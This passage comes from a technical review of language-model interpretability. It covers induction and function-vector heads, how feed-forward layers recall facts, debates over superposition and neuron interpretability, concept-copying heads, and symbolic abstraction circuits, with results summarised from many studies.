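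On three sentence-level tasks, Hapax reduced accuracy from 39.2% to 9.4% in the standard version but raised it from 4.7% to 18.1% when the right answer never appeared in the examples. This increase doesn't show that Hapax makes models better at abstract tasks, because Hapax seems to discourage repetition, which helps when repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong. Accuracy was also low on many tasks in both models, so the result covers fairly simple abilities.

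The experiment helps explain what the early jump measures. The token-loss difference rose suddenly in the normal model but worsened over training in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues counted only positions that copying couldn't predict, the normal model showed no sudden jump, and the two models didn't differ significantly. So the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism applies best to the general fall in loss, much of which comes from repeated text, and doesn't carry over to tasks that require new answers.

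### Stepping stone or one of several parts

Hapax also tests the stepping-stone explanation. The model never went through the sudden formation of induction heads, but function-vector heads still developed and abstractive tasks still depended on them, so that event isn't required for them to develop.

A weaker version remains possible because some prefix matching survived. It developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps, and much of it no longer supported copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. These heads could still find relevant earlier positions, which might help a function-vector head form.

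Şahin and colleagues also found that prefix matching needs little training to begin. In a model with random weights, they replaced the output of one early layer with output from a partly trained model. The new output contained information about previous tokens. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Removing the incentive to copy can't remove a tendency partly present in the initial weights, so completely preventing prefix matching during training would be a stronger test.

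Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse, adding copying examples to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each example was a short span of random tokens followed by an exact copy. In the two smaller models, this moved induction to earlier layers and spread it over slightly more heads, but few-shot performance stayed about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads, and did better on tasks like those of Todd and colleagues.

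The model that had not practised copying also depended more on its induction heads. Removing the top 2% in each layer lowered its score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% in the model that had. Random ablations lowered the scores by 4.0% and 2.6% respectively. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra practice produces redundant heads instead of ones the model needs. But the copied spans replaced some natural text, which may account for part of the difference, and they didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

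Results from newer models support the remaining interpretation, that the two kinds of head are separate parts with different shares of the work. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to a text: an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer, a model that began with four layers and grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and a looped model that applied the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot performance and removing induction heads did more to the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

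But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. The grown model had inherited much of its induction, since ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

The relative importance of the two kinds of head also changed with position in the text. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important throughout the 4,096-token texts, even though induction heads contributed more to the improvement between tokens 50 and 500.

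## Feed-forward layers: from tokens to words, facts and features

An attention head that copies from the prompt can't supply a fact the prompt doesn't contain. To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must use information stored in its weights. Much of this information seems to be in the feed-forward layers, which Elhage and colleagues left out of their small models. These layers also help turn word pieces into representations of whole words and names.

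### What a neuron adds

Once its attention patterns are fixed, an attention-only model adds up all contributions to a logit. This is why a single head that made "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely also made "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

A feed-forward layer adds a nonlinear step at each position. If x is the vector at that position, the layer's output is

FF(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x + b_i) · v_i + c.

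Each term in the sum is one neuron. The vector k_i determines what the neuron responds to, b_i sets a threshold, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The output of f is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector v_i by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Both v_i and c are the same for every text.

Suppose an attention head has copied "keep" into the position of "in". A neuron there receives 1 from the copied "keep" and 1 from the current "in", and its bias b_i is −1.5. When both words are present, its activation is 0.5. If v_i raises the logit of "mind" by 6 per unit of activation, the neuron adds 3 to that logit. When only one word is present, as in "keep … at" or "parked in", the sum is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron adds nothing. A linear step could not do this, because its response to both words is the sum of its responses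 to each, and if those were zero, the sum would be too.

Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two terms:

a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) · (u_i · x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. This activation can be negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

### Neurons as stored patterns

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each k_i detects a pattern in the text and each v_i stores what tends to come next. They called these vectors keys and values, which are separate from the keys and values of attention heads. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles.

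Graduate students read the 25 passages that most activated each of ten randomly chosen neurons per layer. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Most patterns up to layer 9 concerned particular words, while patterns in later layers more often concerned meaning.

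The evidence for the stored predictions is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each v_i by the unembedding and checked whether the top token matched the one that came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. They almost never matched in the first ten layers, and in later layers they matched for only up to 3.5% of neurons, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The unembedding may also be a poor way to interpret the output of early layers.

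A layer's prediction combines the outputs of many neurons. On a typical text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron.

### From word pieces to whole names

A tokenizer may split "Pietro Mennea", an Italian sprinter's name, into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". No single piece identifies him. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so "nea" is the first position where the whole name can be available. Attention heads can copy information about the earlier pieces there, and neurons can respond to the combination, as in the "keep in" example.

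*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised model reading "Michael Jordan". At "Jordan", a feed-forward layer first combines the two names into a feature for the person. Feed-forward weights then connect that feature to facts about him, adding information that the input doesn't contain.

Some real neurons respond to short sequences of this kind. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so an attention head must have brought in that information. Other neurons in these models respond to a particular letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

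A neuron can also learn to detect an abbreviation and then the phrase it stands for. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes a neuron that at first detected "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

### Recalling who owns Beats Music

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" and similar prompts. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and GPT-J, and included only prompts that the model completed correctly. They concluded that recall usually has three steps:

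1. At "Music", the last token of the subject, early feed-forward layers add many facts and associations about Beats Music.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position.
3. Later heads at the final position attend to "Music" and extract "Apple".

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the vector holds loose associations as well as facts. They then measured what share of the 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, this share came close to 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it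 was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the information wasn't in the embeddings.

Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token lowered the share in GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

To study the other two steps, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to chosen tokens, across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore tends to reach the final position before information about the subject.

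They counted an extraction whenever the output of an attention layer at the final position, read through the unembedding, had the model's answer as its top token. These are the shares of prompts in GPT-2 with at least one extraction:

| What the final position could attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% |
| Only itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| Only tokens outside the subject | 30.2% |
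| Only the subject | 31.5% |

The heads do more than pass on the subject's strongest association, since the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject's last token before extraction. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave later heads the subject's vectors from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

Attention heads store some facts themselves. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's OV table raised most for one of the subject's tokens. This resembles the one-layer skip-trigram from "Israel" and "K" to "nes". Feed-forward layers at the final position produced the answer directly in 31.3% of prompts, and no attention layer did so in about a third of prompts. The three steps are therefore the most common of several routes.

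### How well the account has held up

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two main locations in every language model it tested: early layers at the tokens that name the subject, and middle to late layers at the last token. In LLaVA models, which extend a language model to take images as input, it found only the later location active. The early layers that recall facts from a written name apparently don't do so when the subject comes from a picture.

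Feed-forward layers may not handle the early steps of factual recall in every model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored the normal output of one component at a time. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the correct answer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention layers at that token also had a large effect, concentrated in one layer.

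A second test gave the opposite result. Choe and colleagues restored the whole vector at a layer but kept the attention or feed-forward output corrupted in the layers that had mattered most. In Qwen, corrupted attention removed only 8% of the benefit, while corrupted feed-forward output removed 84%. In a third test, they set outputs to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many subject-related words the model still favoured. Early attention again mattered in Qwen, and also in LLaMA-3.2-3B. They trust this result more, because information can take other routes around a single corrupted attention layer.

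Even so, the result doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen stores facts in attention layers. Early attention also carries information from the first part of a name to its last token. Without that information, the model may fail to identify the subject and so fail to recall the fact, whichever layers store it.

The account of the final position has changed more. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises later findings that several mechanisms contribute to recall and their effects add up. Suppose one component raises the logits of all tokens associated with Beats Music by 3, including "Apple" and "headphones", and another raises those of all large company names by 3. "Apple" gains 6 and every other token at most 3, although neither component retrieves the owner. The paper also cites evidence that researchers can separate information about the relation from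 information about the subject at the final token, and move the relation information to another prompt. This fits the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found.

The lookup inside the feed-forward layers has been harder to break into steps. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried and had difficulty finding any clean sub-steps, possibly because facts are largely arbitrary. Nothing in the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so the steps between name and sport don't have to mean anything on their own.

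*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) instead looked for the fewest layers that the subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall a fact. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these minimal paths often skipped most layers but included several necessary intermediate changes. The model could also recall the same fact through several paths. Ablation can therefore miss a path that the model normally uses, as it can with backup heads.

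### Superposition

If a fact depends on many neurons, each neuron may also contribute to many facts. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, is one explanation of how this could work. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. The model can use these directions for extra features, though the features then interfere with each other to some extent.

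Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, so the model recovers the first feature exactly. When the first two are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together.

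The same could happen in a feed-forward layer with fewer neurons than features. Several features would then have to share a neuron, which would respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that neurons aren't a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic and many other researchers turned to the features of sparse autoencoders instead.

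### Are neurons already clean?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata divides each neuron into two "poles", its positive activations and its negative activations. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

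Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that respond to one meaning and to neighbouring ones, as with "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata thinks the mixtures in the last layer of Inception v1 had a different cause. After architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

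The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because the comparison is with random text, as it was for the rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair.

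These results show that strong activations matter most and that short descriptions capture much of what they do, but not that a short list of neurons explains a prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, counting an expert that is always active raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The inneratom-ai study measured only how many neurons a model needs, so it doesn't test the claim that 90% have one main job.

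In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic focus on what a neuron writes rather than what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the next word should be the start of "John the Ripper", the name of a password-cracking program, and when it should be the name of the fourth Gospel's writer. The neuron's inputs cover two unrelated topics, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

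When they returned to facts, they found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. Recall can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable. This partly addresses the difficulty that Nanda and colleagues met, though it doesn't supply the clean sequence of steps they were looking for.

To read a neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens. Where the logit lens applies the unembedding directly, the J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix J_l. As *jspace-lenses*, a collection of such matrices, defines it,

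J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l,

which estimates how a small change in the residual stream at layer l affects the final vector. The average covers many prompts, so it can miss effects that depend on context. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Those models are much older and smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, so the result is a reason to check the readings with ablations, as Shone and Dunlap did, more than a refutation of them.

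If neurons are good units, researchers can study a model's own parts instead of training a second model and checking whether its features are real. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. In detection, neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

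Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs much more compression. The 48-layer GPT-2, for instance, has 307,200 neurons, all writing to a stream of 1,600 dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much noise.

Compression in the residual stream would complicate circuit tracing even if every neuron had a single clear function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which treats neurons as polysemantic, points out that two units can have a large weight between them without ever being active together. The weights between neurons, like the entries in an attention head's tables, are therefore not always reliable evidence of what the model does.

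## Attention heads that copy concepts and apply abstract rules

An ordinary induction head completes "A B … A" with "B". Olsson and colleagues' translation head fits a looser rule, "A* B* … A → B", where A* and B* only have to resemble A and B. The same circuit structure can implement this rule if earlier layers supply the information about meaning.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts that give labelled examples of two classes and then a new item. The heads that read the labels are in effect induction heads that match on class. About two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came most recently.

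### Copying a whole word

Translation is hard to explain as token-by-token copying. A tokenizer may split the French "pommes de terre" into four tokens and the English "potatoes" into two, so the tokens don't pair up one to one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

One test uses words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens ending in "bar", then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". A head that copies only the next token would carry "w" to the second "bar", while a head that copies the whole word would also carry information about "ax", which the model needs one position later.

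The researchers stored each head's output at the second "bar" and patched it into a prompt whose first half contained unrelated tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. A head's concept-copying score is

average of [P(second token of the word | output patched in) − P(second token of the word | no patch)],

taken over 1,024 names and other terms. For the token-copying score, they put random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the first one.

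A head could get a high concept-copying score by copying any two consecutive tokens, even unrelated ones. To check for this, Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second token in a sequence of random tokens. In all four models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the largest effect for random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. The concept induction heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units.

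Concept-copying and token-copying scores were not correlated, and the two kinds of head attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token. Its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the word's last token, where information about the whole word is available. A few heads do both, including the one with the third-highest token-copying score, which also attended to "ane".

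### Two routes for copying

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. In Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows:

| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
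| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by token or by meaning. The term "dual-route" comes from the psychology of reading, where one theory is that people can either sound out a word's letters or recognise the word as a unit. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that only the second route still worked.

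Llama-2-7B made similar errors when the researchers removed its top 32 token induction heads and had it copy a sentence. It wrote "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list.

The division was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token induction heads gave mixed results. It was also weaker for single-token words. Token induction heads may be able to help translate these, since the token and the word are the same unit.

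Feucht and colleagues tested whether concept induction heads carry meaning or spelling by patching between translation prompts. They took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not which word was translated. However, the same head ranks first in both groups in each of the Llama models, so the groups aren't fully separate.

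Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of these heads to pick out parts of Llama-2-7B's residual stream. In the part that concept induction heads read, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" is closest to "Beijing". Such analogies worked 80% of the time in this part, compared with 47% on the unprocessed vectors. They used the weights of token induction heads to pick out a part that handles word forms, where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing".

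### Choosing between several earlier matches

A head that copies the right kind of information still fails if it attends to the wrong position. For instance, if a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the next "San" could be followed by "Antonio" or "Francisco".

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studies this problem with synthetic sequences. For example, a sequence might repeat the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. Within a chunk, "c" is followed by "a" in "b c a" but by "b" in "c b a", so predicting the next token requires identifying the current chunk. A harder version groups the chunks into larger chunks, which also repeat.

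In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers increasingly attended to the right successor as the sequence went on. Induction heads in earlier layers kept spreading their attention over all the successors. The same difference appeared in English. One prompt described seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then ended "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". The same pattern held across 32 prompts.

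Matching a longer prefix isn't enough in the English case. "Alamo" first appears after "Antonio", and a position can't attend to later ones, so the key at "Antonio" can't contain information about it. The model must either have learned in training that the two go together or find the first "Alamo" and include its link to "Antonio" in the query.

For the synthetic sequences, the researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read one head's output) to tell whether a chunk had the same type as the one before it. The probes were more than 90% accurate for several heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads. One of them, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, looks like a plain previous-token head because it always attends one token back.

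After this head was removed, the induction head examined still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right chunk. If the removed head copied only the previous token's identity, the next layer's induction heads should have stopped finding successors at all. By this depth, the vector one position back can already contain information about earlier tokens, so a chain of heads that each look back one token can carry a longer stretch of context. Other previous-token heads may have kept the simple match working after the ablation.

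Removing every head whose probe was more than 85% accurate sharply lowered the models' accuracy and made induction heads attend to the right context less often. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. Four models from other families or generations showed signs of the same circuit.

### Rules for tokens that have not occurred before

In all these cases, something in the prompt or in training links the current text to an earlier passage. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task where only the pattern recurs. Leaving out the separators, a prompt might read:

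- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe

In the first two lines the third token repeats the first, a rule that the researchers write as ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the rule ABB, it would be "ixe". The tokens are random and no line shares any with another, so an ordinary induction head has no earlier "ks" or "ixe" to match. Llama-3.1-70B still answers correctly 95% of the time after two examples. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

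1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the third token of each example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first one, because the tokens match. They write that token's place in the example instead of its identity, so both examples get the same variable, A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each example and copy the variable A.
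3. In late layers, retrieval heads use A to find the token with that role in the unfinished line, and copy "ks".

To separate variables from tokens, the researchers built pairs of prompts that have the same answer under different rules:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
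| ABA, with a variable patched in from ABB | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ixe (predicted) |

A head whose output pushes the model towards "ixe" must carry something about the rule rather than just an answer, since "ixe" is the right answer to neither original prompt. To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the last line, so that patching should carry over the literal token.

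The patches had effects at the positions and in the order of depth that the account predicts, and the attention patterns also fit it. When the researchers removed heads from any of the three groups, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had removed nearly all the heads in the model.

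The three stages appeared in all nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models tested. Four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The stages also appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words. In word analogies, however, the importance of individual heads correlated weakly or negatively with their importance in the other tasks, so different heads seem to carry out the stages there.

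Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Their scores correlated only weakly with prefix-matching scores (0.11), but strongly with function-vector scores (0.86). Their queries and keys mainly represent a position within an example, so they find the same slot in earlier examples and copy the variable there. This is induction in a loose sense, since ordinary induction heads match on what came just before.

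Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the circuit in three smaller models as the number of examples grew. Gemma 2 2B got 17% of ABA prompts right with one example and 99% with ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their effects became up to eight times as large. Wessel then gave the model one example but replaced the outputs of all three groups of heads with those from a ten-example prompt. Accuracy rose to 88%, compared with 67% when only the retrieval heads' outputs were replaced.

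The later stages work even without examples. Given only an unfinished line, Gemma followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching 16 of its 208 heads raised this to 56%. Gemma completed the same line with the line's first token if the patch came from an ABA prompt, and with the second if the patch came from an ABB prompt. The examples therefore seem to supply a signal to a circuit that training has already built.

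### Training data that favour abstract variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on this kind of task, with one example per prompt. To test whether a model had learned the rule separately from the tokens, they averaged its residual stream at the example's third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave the answer for the other rule.

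Varied training data raised the flip rate in every comparison:

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

In the last row, each tied token appeared only as A or only as B during training, so a model could solve the task by remembering each token's role. Accuracy on prompts like those in training was near its maximum at every level. When every token was tied and the researchers reversed the roles, models with a small vocabulary failed, but models with a larger vocabulary succeeded.

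A model can also reach the abstract solution late. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer model learned to answer correctly while its flip rate was still zero, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A model with two layers and two heads per layer took longer to solve the task but had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest it was too small for the statistical shortcut.

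These models formed symbol abstraction heads, the first part of Yang and colleagues' circuit, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the last position kept the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate subspaces, and the following layers rotated these subspaces depending on the rule, which put the right token where the output layer reads it. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads form only with more rules and more uncertainty about which one applies. There was also only one example, so the models had nothing to combine across examples.

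The flip rate was 90–100% in three transformers that lacked features thought to help with symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values. It reached 100% in a feed-forward network with no attention, though Li and Webb had to add the vector to the whole hidden state because that network has no separate stream for each token. They conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture. But a network without attention has no heads that could form the three-stage circuit. A high flip rate therefore shows that a rule has its own representation, but can't establish that a model uses that circuit to apply the rule.

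### The same relation in another format

All the ABA prompts have the same layout, so they don't test whether a representation survives a change of format, as a more abstract one should. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tenses, as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions.

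They selected heads in two ways. Activation patching, as in Todd and colleagues' work, gave the heads that make up function vectors. For the other selection, they recorded a head's output on 1,050 prompts and compared every pair of outputs. The head's score is the rank correlation between

- how similar its outputs are on two prompts, and
- whether the two prompts show the same relation, in any format.

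Adding the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. "Concept" here means a relation such as "opposite of", whereas Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads carry the meaning of a word.

The two selections contained largely different heads, though in similar layers. In each model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they retained some information about prompt format.

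To compare what the vectors do, the researchers gave the models prompts with three pairs of antonyms, two English–French translations and a final word. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally favours the French translation and gives "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They added vectors for the antonym relation and recorded which tokens gained most, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
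|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The function vectors therefore encoded both the relation and the language or layout of the prompts they came from, including even the bracket before a multiple-choice answer. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that patching function-vector heads changes the output language.

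Concept vectors are more consistent than function vectors but less powerful. They had little effect on prompts without examples, and activation patching between formats still picked out the function-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may identify a task that function-vector heads then carry out. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may be a backup circuit that the model rarely needs. The selection method required each head to represent all seven relations, so it could have missed heads that represent just one independently of format.

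### Are these symbols and concepts?

Yang and colleagues require a symbol to be invariant, so that A is the same whichever token fills it, and to work by indirection, pointing to content stored elsewhere.

The evidence for invariance varies by model. In Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier trained on the heads' outputs could tell ABA from ABB with more than 98% accuracy on tokens it had never seen, although the outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens. Wessel used patching to test whether models can use the invariant part. With one example in the prompt, patching in symbolic induction outputs from a prompt with entirely different tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ABA to 83%, the same as patching in outputs from matching tokens. Outputs from different tokens had 69% of the effect of matching ones in Gemma 2 2B and 52% in Qwen 3 4B.

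Another of Wessel's experiments supports indirection. Adding a function vector for ABA, scaled up 25 times, to Gemma prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads removed, accuracy reached only 13%. The vector specifies which token to use, but the model still needs later heads to retrieve it.

Symbolic induction heads are largely the same as function-vector heads, so Opiełka and colleagues' results limit how far they can be called symbolic. The two sets of findings are compatible if these heads ignore which tokens fill a role but still depend on the format of the prompt. "Symbol" then fairly describes a variable within a familiar layout, but not a representation that works the same way in every format.

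The evidence that attention heads represent concepts is stronger for words than for relations. Transferring the outputs of concept induction heads carries a word's meaning into another language, although Feucht and colleagues cite evidence that such representations lean towards English on some tasks. For relations, the most format-independent representations found so far aren't the ones that most affect the model's answer.

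Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models implement symbols exactly or only approximate them. They point out that the same question arises for people, whose reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, not only on its logical form.

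## Circuits of many heads in a single task

The ABA prompts needed three kinds of attention head working in turn. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, using an ordinary English sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", the indirect object, over "John", the subject. The paper attributed most of this preference to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

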